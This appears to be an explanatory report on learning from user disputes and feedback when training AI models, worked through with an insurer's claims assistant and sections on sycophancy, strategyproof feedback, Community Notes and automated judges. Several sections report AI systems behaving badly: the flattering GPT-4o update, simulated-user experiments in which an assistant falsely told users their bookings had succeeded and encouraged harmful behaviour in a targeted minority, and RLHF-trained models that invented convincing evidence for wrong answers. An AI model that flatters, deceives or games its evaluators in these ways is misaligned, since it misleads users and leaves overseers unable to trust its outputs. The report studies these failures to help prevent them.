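They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false statement. Of the trained models that are no more sycophantic than the original, the correction produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But developers have to know which statements are false. An insurer that keeps records of failed challenges has a supply of false statements, with a ruling on each.

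### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

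OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Changes to memory and the freshness of data may also have contributed, and OpenAI called its account an early assessment, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

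A thumbs-down gives no grounds and no correct answer, so it contains even less information than the claims handler's override. A user may give a thumbs-up because the output confirms their mistaken belief.

Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over doubts like the testers', even when user data looks favourable.

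### Users who reward harmful answers

Training on approval can also produce a model that treats some users much worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

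In another setting, users talked to the assistant as they would to a therapist, for example about a temptation to take drugs. The researchers had a small share of these users give a thumbs-up when the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

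The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

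The models are old and the users were simulated, but the GPT-4o update later produced a milder form of the problem with real users. The insurer could face something similar if anxious customers tend to thank the assistant for telling them not to bother with an appeal. Training on their thanks could teach it to discourage the people least likely to complain.

### People who challenge for their own ends

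Some people will use challenges to try to change a model. A broker might challenge every refusal that affects a client, hoping that the model becomes more generous. A few people can have a large effect. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that feedback from a single ordinary user changed a model's behaviour for everyone.

The most direct defence is to rule on challenges before training on them. If the insurer trains only on challenges that a specialist has upheld, filing many weak ones takes up the specialist's time but does not affect the model. The broker can still bias training in customers' favour by disputing only refusals, even if every ruling is right.

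The insurer can also limit how much one person's challenges count. This would have helped with the medical model for which one clinician wrote 71% of the comments. But a limit does not stop a group that acts together, and it penalises experts who raise many sound challenges, so it suits raw ratings better than adjudicated disputes.

A different approach is to remove the incentive to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as *strategyproof* if no labeller can expect a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Averaging ratings is not strategyproof. Suppose five people rate how lenient the assistant should be, and their honest ratings are 30, 40, 50, 50 and 80. The average is 50, but the last person can raise it to 54 by answering 100, while the median stays at 50.

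### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, looks at who agrees as well as how many. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain the core of the calculation, which predicts each rating as

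rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ reflects how generous raters are in general, and i_u how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, and their product is high when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. The system estimates all of these from the ratings. Its basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between -0.5 and 0.5.

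Suppose 80% of raters have a viewpoint of 1 and 20% have a viewpoint of -1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone.

| Note | Average rating, larger group | Average rating, smaller group | Overall average | i_n | f_n | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.45 | No |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Yes |

Note A has the higher average because the larger group loves it, but only Note B appeals to both groups. An insurer could treat brokers and fraud investigators as the two groups. If both support a change to how the assistant explains refusals, self-interest is unlikely to be the reason. But their agreement would not settle what an appeal deadline is, because the policy sets it.

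Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. With realistic numbers of ratings, it left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished even when every rater was honest. A minority of 5% to 20% of raters could also block notes they targeted, so requiring agreement among raters helps keep bad notes from being published but also makes good ones easier to suppress. In practice, X published 8.3% of the notes that users submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours.

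Since February 2026, X has also had its language model, Grok, draft notes and revise them after users object. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. The process resembles a contestability channel up to the point where Grok revises a note, but the paper does not cover whether anyone used the objections in training.

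Almost half of users' suggestions (48.8%) contained neither a link nor a checkable claim. Revised notes included 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. Notes generally became more helpful as users commented, and suggestions that challenged a claim brought some of the largest gains. Gains were smaller when the suggestions came from people with extreme political leanings.

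Even so, only 1.8% of these notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of notes by people and 14.1% of notes that AI systems wrote without this process. One likely reason is that these notes had few raters, with a median of 5 against 23 for notes by people. The posts may also have been harder, as most had attracted no other notes.

Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, which would train language models on the ratings. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a new note, and the system would calculate i_n from these predictions and use it as the reward. A note that one side liked and the other disliked would therefore receive a low reward. The paper reports no results from such training. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) later used the same name for training on scientific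 citations, which reflect a paper's popularity and do not require agreement between opposing groups.

Li and colleagues also warn that a model trained this way might write notes that persuade everyone but are wrong. Agreement across groups would not protect against such notes, because both groups would have missed the same error.

### Wrong answers that look right

If an insurer rewards its model for each assessment that nobody challenges, the model could earn the reward by making fewer mistakes or by making them harder to see. A handler can check an assessment that cites "steroid treatment, letter dated 4 March" more easily than one that gives only "recent treatment applies", which has no detail to check. Sycophantic answers may also escape challenge, since research reviewed in *SWAY* (2026) has found that they make users more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

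*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary preference training has this effect. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained models with RLHF, using two reward models for the questions and two simple automatic tests for the programs.

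They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge whether outputs were correct, without telling them which model had produced each one. Readers had the full story and three minutes per question, and programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The last column shows how often they approved wrong outputs on questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

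| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. In the first row, the evaluators would have caught 59 of every 100 wrong answers before training and 35 afterwards. A developer who counted objections would have recorded this 41% drop as an improvement, although the answers were just as wrong. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. The programmers who evaluated them spent slightly longer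 on the trained model's programs and ran more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the missed errors.

Later work casts doubt on how typical these results are. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories. The model being trained received only the opening of each story, which in about 87% of cases was not enough to answer the question. It could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, so it could learn only to sound persuasive. The software also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

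Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model that reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the choice of model or the added reasoning also mattered. They examined only one setting and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on feedback can reward misleading people, but question how much this happens in ordinary RLHF.

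Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies cut long texts short in training, and that real reviewers have no time to check long documents either. The second point applies to many contestability channels. If the insurer's reward model receives the assessment but not the doctor's letter, it has the same problem as the reward models in the experiment. The insurer should therefore give any person or model that scores an assessment the documents needed to check it.

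An output can draw fewer objections than another without being better, as Community Notes illustrates. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that users rejected 1.1% of a language model's notes as unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of notes by people. But only 13% of the model's notes reached helpful status, which reflects approval across groups, compared with 18% of the human ones. The model's notes also received fewer ratings, partly because the model could not submit them as early, and having fewer ratings lowers both percentages.

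One remedy is to penalise errors instead of challenges. Suppose handlers challenge a wrong assessment with probability c, and the insurer rechecks a random 2% of the unchallenged ones, as in an audit. If an error found through a challenge counts once and an error found by rechecking counts 50 times, the expected penalty for an error is

c × 1 + (1 - c) × 0.02 × 50 = 1

whatever c is, so the model gains nothing by hiding its mistakes. This works only if the recheck finds errors that handlers miss, and the large weights make training less stable.

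### Yielding and holding firm

A model that has learned from challenges properly should accept sound ones and resist unsound ones. Two rates measure this:

- the *yield rate* is the share of sound challenges after which the model corrects its answer
- the *hold rate* is the share of unsound challenges after which the model keeps its correct answer.

A model that always changes its answer when challenged has a yield rate of up to 100% and a hold rate of zero, and one that never does has the reverse. Suppose the insurer's assistant answers 1,000 questions, 900 of them correctly, and training on successful challenges changes its rates as follows.

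| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Yield rate | 50% | 90% |
| Hold rate | 95% | 80% |
| Correct answers if users challenge every answer | 900 + 50 - 45 = 905 | 900 + 90 - 180 = 810 |
| Correct answers if overseers challenge 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones | 900 + 30 - 2 = 928 | 900 + 54 - 8 = 946 |

Engineers who tested the assistant only on disputes that people had won would see the yield rate rise from 50% to 90% but miss the fall in the hold rate. The change helps trained handlers, who mostly challenge wrong answers, but harms customers who question everything.

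According to Lee, when users challenge every answer, the challenges raise accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k is the share of right answers that it drops. A model that is more accurate to begin with has more right answers to drop. Before training, the limit is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.05), or about 91%, just above the assistant's initial accuracy of 90%. After training, it is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.20), or about 82%.

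The unsound challenges in such a test should be as convincing as the sound ones. If a sound challenge cites the correct clause on appeals, an unsound one should cite the clause on missing documents as though it applied. Some users should repeat their objection several times, and the assistant should be allowed to reason before it gives its final answer. Some challenges are right that the assistant made a mistake but wrong about the correct answer. If the assistant says 30 days, the claimant insists on 90, and both are wrong, the assistant should give up its own answer without adopting hers.

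## Testing whether disputes improve the system

After retraining a model on disputes, engineers need to check whether it makes fewer mistakes. They can use some of the disputes as part of the test if they keep those disputes out of training.

### From a ruling to a test case

A dispute record contains most of the information needed for a test. For the asthma claim, the insurer would store the documents given to the model and a check that the new assessment does not treat the date of the letter as the date of the treatment. The check should not require a decision to pay, because the specialist relied on records the model never had. A request for those records should also pass.

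*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes how a company can turn failures of its AI agents into test cases. Domain experts remove sensitive details and write a case that reproduces the failure. Engineers use the case while they work on a repair, and add it to a permanent test set once the repair is in the software. For safety rules, the agent must pass every one of several trials. A model that is right 90% of the time passes all five of five independent trials only 59% of the time. Engineers only add cases under this procedure, but an insurer would also have to retire some, because a change to the policy can make an old ruling wrong.

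A model may have memorized the answers to cases it was trained on, so some disputes must be kept for testing only. Near-copies of a dispute must all go in the same set, either training or test. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for NVIDIA's staff that received 495 thumbs-down ratings in three months. Few users explained their rating, so engineers had to look for the causes by hand. In about 3% of the sample they checked for this fault, the assistant had reworded the question wrongly, for example by expanding "RESS", the company's real estate team, to "Resource". The engineers generated 5,000 examples from such questions, trained on 80% of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. Accuracy rose by 3.7%. But if they split the examples after generating them, as the description suggests, versions of the same original question could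 be in both the training and the test data.

Splitting the data by date is safer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for a customer support system at Airbnb in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, training on the earlier 90% of their data and testing on the latest 10%. Even so, a test set becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose between models. Engineers who try twenty versions of a model and release the one with the best score are partly choosing the version that was luckiest on those cases.

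### Why fewer disputes may not mean fewer errors

Suppose the insurer's model writes 10,000 assessments a month and 500 are wrong. Handlers notice 40% of the errors and dispute 60% of those, so they file 500 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 120 disputes. After retraining, they file 60, which could happen in any of three ways. The model may now make only 250 errors. It may still make 500 while handlers notice only 20% of them. Or handlers may notice the same share but file half as often, because they are busy or think nobody acts on disputes. The number of disputes could also rise after a real improvement, if handlers see that their disputes lead to changes and start to file more.

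The insurer could tell these explanations apart by measuring what share of errors handlers catch. It could add 100 assessments with known errors to the queue and remove those assessments before they reach a customer. If handlers dispute 24 of them, they catch about 24% of errors, so 120 disputes suggest about 500 errors. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

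### Four measures of success

| Measure | What to calculate |
|---|---|
| Recurrence | The share of new cases that could provoke the disputed error in which the model makes it |
| Audited error rate | The share of outputs chosen by chance that reviewers find wrong |
| Time to fix | The time from a ruling until a model that passes the tests is in use |
| New errors | The share of outputs the old model got right that the new one gets wrong |

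Testing for **recurrence** requires new cases. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a system that builds "sibling" tasks, which differ in their details but could produce the same error. For the asthma dispute, these might be letters about back surgery or diabetes that mention old treatment. The system attributes the error to the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of three or more siblings, and treats it as specific to the original task if it never recurs. Three siblings is a small sample for concluding that an error is task-specific, since an error that occurs on 30% of such letters has a 34% chance of not appearing in any of three.

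Recurrence may also fall for a reason unrelated to the disputes, such as the insurer switching to a better underlying model in the same month. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) separates the two explanations for AI coding agents by replaying past failures in two copies of a project that are identical except that one contains the fix. Some replays use older models to check whether upgrades explain why a failure stopped. The insurer could likewise train its new model with and without the disputes and test both versions on the same letters.

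The audited error rate covers mistakes that nobody disputed, including wrong payments. After each update, auditors should draw a new random sample large enough to give the margin of error the insurer needs.

**Time to fix** must include rulings that nobody has acted on yet. If engineers fix four of ten faults within two weeks and leave the other six for half a year, the median for the completed fixes is under two weeks, but the median for all ten is more than six months. The insurer can estimate how many errors a delay allows. If the model misreads 15 letters a week, a fix that takes twelve weeks allows 180 errors, while one that takes three weeks allows 45. At Airbnb, updating the models had taken three months, and Zhao and colleagues cut this to weeks by having support agents record their judgments as they worked.

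Their pilot comes close to the complete loop. Forty agents chose between two suggested replies, explained in writing whether they had used one, and pointed out missing information. People and a language model then checked the annotations before retraining. They mainly checked that the annotations matched what the agent had done, so an agent's mistake could pass. On later cases, the share of correct replies rose from 85.1% to 88.2%, compared with 86.8% after training on annotations made separately from live work. The pilot did not test how much the written reasons contributed.

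An update can improve a model's average accuracy and still introduce **new errors**. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the *negative flip rate* as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. Suppose the insurer's old and new models both assess 10,000 claims and recommend different outcomes for 500 of them. The new model is right on 300 of these, and the old model is right on the other 200. The new model makes 100 fewer mistakes overall but introduces 200 new ones. If the old model was right on 9,000 claims in total, the negative flip rate is 200/9,000, or 2.2%.

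Reviewers can find these numbers by examining only the 500 claims on which the models differ. When two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the claim cannot affect the comparison. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turns this into a formal test of whether an update is safe. In the experiments that needed human labels, the test took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when reviewers labelled cases whether or not the models agreed. The method works for a choice between "pay" and "refuse" but not for judging free text, where two assessments nearly always differ in wording.

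A small regression set can miss new errors. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes tests that combine known failures with previously correct outputs, using 30% to 100% as many correct outputs as failures. If 2.2% of previously correct outputs become wrong after an update (the negative flip rate), a test with 50 of them has about a one-in-three chance of catching none of these errors.

Airbnb's results include a trade-off of this kind. Training on replies that agents clearly preferred raised a helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the score for citing the right documents from 0.123 to 0.109. When the engineers kept only preferred replies that agents had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137.

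### Measuring with an imperfect judge

Three of the four measures require deciding whether thousands of outputs are correct. Companies increasingly give this work to a language model, known as an automated judge, whose mistakes distort the results. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta uses disputes to improve such judges. The judges evaluate agents that talk to customers on behalf of merchants, and must decide whether a conversation failed and why. The reason matters because developers need to improve an agent that could have answered but did not, whereas they can only ask the merchant for information it never supplied.

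Disagreements between people and the judge go through these steps:

1. The judge and a human reviewer label a conversation independently. The reviewer does not see the judge's answer.
2. If they agree, their label is final.
3. If they disagree, a more reliable reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides.
4. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them.

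How the team responds to a disagreement between the judge and the human reviewer depends on its cause. If the reviewer made a mistake, the team corrects the label and may retrain or reassign the reviewer. If the guidelines were unclear, the team revises them, and if the judge was wrong, engineers improve it. The team also mixes cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work without telling them, and tests each new version of the judge on a fixed set of expert-approved cases. When the judge and the reviewer make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so finding the mistake requires an independent audit.

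Luo and Gao measure the judge's accuracy with the *net detection rate*:

net detection rate = true-positive rate - false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of real defects that the judge reports, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound conversations that it reports as defective. A perfect judge has a net detection rate of 1, and a judge that guesses has a rate of 0. If p is the true share of conversations with a defect, the share the judge reports is on average

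reported share = false-positive rate + net detection rate × p

Suppose the judge flags 80% of defective conversations and 10% of sound ones, so the net detection rate is 0.7. If defects fall from 10% to 6% of conversations, the reported share falls from 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 17% to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 14.2%. The real improvement is 4 percentage points, but the reported one is only 2.8. With 1,000 conversations before the change and 1,000 after, the margin of error for this judge is about 3.2 points, so the reported improvement could be due to chance. With a perfect judge, the margin would be about 2.4 points, well below the 4-point improvement that judge would report.

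Engineers can estimate the true share by subtracting the false-positive rate from the measured share and dividing by the net detection rate, which here gives (0.142 - 0.1)/0.7 = 6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with a confidence interval that also accounts for uncertainty in the judge's two rates.

The correction fails if those rates change between the two measurements. Suppose defects stay at 10%, but a revised guideline halves the false-positive rate to 0.05. The reported share falls from 17% to 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 12.5%, which is lower than the share reported after the real improvement. Scoring the old conversations again with the new judge avoids this problem.

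A judge can also be better at assessing one model's outputs than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested two judges on answers to biology questions. One judge had a net detection rate of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. In the study's worst case, correcting both models' scores with the same rates made the better model look like the worse one, and the confidence interval excluded the true difference. After retraining, the insurer therefore needs people to check some of the judge's verdicts on both the old and new models.

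### What happened at Meta

Luo and Gao report the judge's net detection rate in four successive audits of live conversations. The last column gives the rate for human reviewers at the final audit.

| What had to be detected | Initial audit | Second audit | Third audit | Final audit | Human reviewers, final audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of the agent | -0.022 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.550 | 0.611 |
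| Missing business information | 0.299 | 0.45 | 0.518 | 0.686 | 0.553 |

The judge was initially no better than chance at detecting the agent's failures, even though it had been in use for more than a year and tests of its components had looked acceptable. Its reports therefore would not have shown any improvement, however large. At the final rate of 0.550, a true fall of 4 points would appear as a fall of 2.2.

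People and the judge together were also more accurate than either alone at deciding whether an agent had completed the customer's task. The combined process was right 82.1% of the time for one agent, compared with 75.6% for the judge alone and 67.9% for people alone. For a second agent, the figures were 81.7%, 75.0% and 75.0%. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals or significance tests.

Over four and a half months of continuous measurement, the team revised guidelines, released new judges, trained reviewers and changed the audit sample, and the reviewers' own net detection rates rose by 0.11 to 0.16. Because the study is observational, it does not show which change helped or what would have happened without the disputes. Over the next ten weeks, progress stopped, and the judge lost about two-fifths of its gain in detecting missing information. The human labels then matched the auditors'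 labels completely, which Luo and Gao treat as a breakdown in the measurement rather than proof that the reviewers had become perfect.

The results also concern only the judges and reviewers. They show that the company recorded and decided disagreements and ended up with better judges, but not that its customer service agents made fewer mistakes.

### Judges that miss the repair

An automated judge can also fail to recognise that a disputed fault is gone, which is the task that matters most here. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, whose experiments with planted errors showed that feedback helps models correct themselves, also used 1,000 complaints from real chatbot conversations. All 1,000 came from the 48% that a model had classified as applying to every user. A person who reviewed 165 of the model's classifications agreed with 86% of them.

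The researchers then selected the cases in which the revision made with feedback fixed the fault and the one made without it did not. A separate judge compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, and it should always have preferred the one that fixed the fault.

| Errors and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, stronger model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
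| Planted, small model | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real, stronger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

For the small model on planted errors, these are the averages in the paper's tables; its text gives 43% and 78%.

Revisions made without feedback contained more style changes, which the judge seemed to reward. Judges also had more trouble with faults they could not have fixed themselves. When the stronger model judged the small model's revisions, it chose the fixed version 88% of the time if it had been able to fix the same fault unaided, and 72% of the time if it had needed feedback.

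The figures for real complaints are much less certain. To decide whether a fault was gone, the researchers used a model that did see the feedback. Its verdicts agreed closely with human checks on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but only weakly on real ones (0.24). So in some cases where the judge supposedly preferred the unfixed version, nothing may have been fixed, or both versions may have been acceptable. Nobody had decided whether the real complaints were correct, so a model that followed a mistaken complaint would have counted as a success.

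The insurer would do better to ask a judge a narrow question, such as "Does this assessment treat the date of the letter as the date of the treatment?", and can take the wording from the dispute record. A question like this is closer to the check that worked well on planted errors, whereas "Which assessment is better?" may lead the judge to reward style.

The experiments also give a rough idea of how much it helps to include a reason in feedback. The small model fixed about 60% of planted errors when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when given an explanation of the solution. The researchers did not train any model on this feedback.

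### A direct comparison

To find out whether documented disputes are worth their cost, an organisation would have to compare them with cheaper data. The insurer could give three groups the same number of reviewer hours:

- one group of handlers overrides the model without giving reasons
- another writes disputes, which specialists decide
- a third group of reviewers labels assessments chosen at random

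The insurer should randomly assign whole teams to the first two groups, because handlers who must explain themselves may object to different outputs. Engineers would then train several copies of the same model on each group's data, since results vary between training runs. They would test every copy on later claims, including payments, and auditors would review the results without knowing which copy produced them. Engineers would also train copies on the same disputes with the grounds and reasons removed, to separate any benefit of the explanations from any benefit of having a specialist decide.

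Equal staff time is hard to define. Suppose it takes two minutes to read an assessment, 10% of assessments are wrong and handlers notice half of the errors, so they spend 40 minutes reading for each error they notice. An override adds one minute, and a dispute adds 24, including the specialist's time. Labelling a random assessment takes three minutes, including reading. The table shows what 200 hours would produce.

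| Data | If reading is free | If reading counts |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 12,000 | 293 |
| Documented disputes | 500 | 188 |
| Random labels | 4,000 | 4,000 |

An insurer whose handlers already check every assessment pays nothing extra for the reading, although it would need 240,000 assessments to collect 12,000 overrides. A company that hires people to look for errors has to include the cost of reading, and a dispute then costs only about 1.6 times as much as an override. The experiment should report the cost comparison both with and without reading.

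The test would also have to be large. If each model assessed a separate sample, auditors would need to review about 2,500 claims per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 8% and 6%. They could review fewer if every model assessed the same claims and the auditors checked only those on which the models differed.

No published study appears to have tested whether training on disputes improves a system. The closest is *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), which compared plain preferences with explained ones. Annotators took 419 seconds on average to read two long answers and choose the better one. Marking passages they liked or disliked and giving reasons raised the total by only 9%, to 455 seconds, presumably because most of the time went into reading. A language model rewrote the disliked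 passages, and the researchers trained on the rewrites. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo score of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on plain preferences. On the usual Elo scale, that difference means winning about 73% of the time, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points. The annotators' objections went into training without a ruling, and the study did not compare disputed outputs with random ones.

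Cost comparisons from other kinds of data are mixed. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) estimates that labelling an image costs 1.2 cents and marking the region that justifies the label costs 3.6 cents. Models trained with the marked regions needed at least three times fewer images, and sometimes ten times fewer. If a company pays for both the label and the region, each image costs four times as much, so a threefold reduction in images would not save money. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, found that none of four methods for choosing informative examples to label did reliably better than choosing at random.

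Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared contested conversations with random ones, using 20,000 of each. A stronger model wrote new answers for both sets, and the researchers trained two smaller models on them. On MT-Bench, a test with short questions, contested conversations gave better results in two of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, random conversations did better in all four, though three of the differences were small. The researchers also let the stronger model read users' complaints before it wrote new answers for the contested conversations. This raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench and lowered them in all four on WildBench.

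These complaints came from ordinary users, and nobody checked whether they were right. The comparison also used equal numbers of conversations but did not account for differences in the work of reviewing them. GPT-4 scored all the answers, so a preference for style like the one Don-Yehiya and colleagues found could have hidden some real improvements. They expect their findings to apply to trained models too, but have not tested this.
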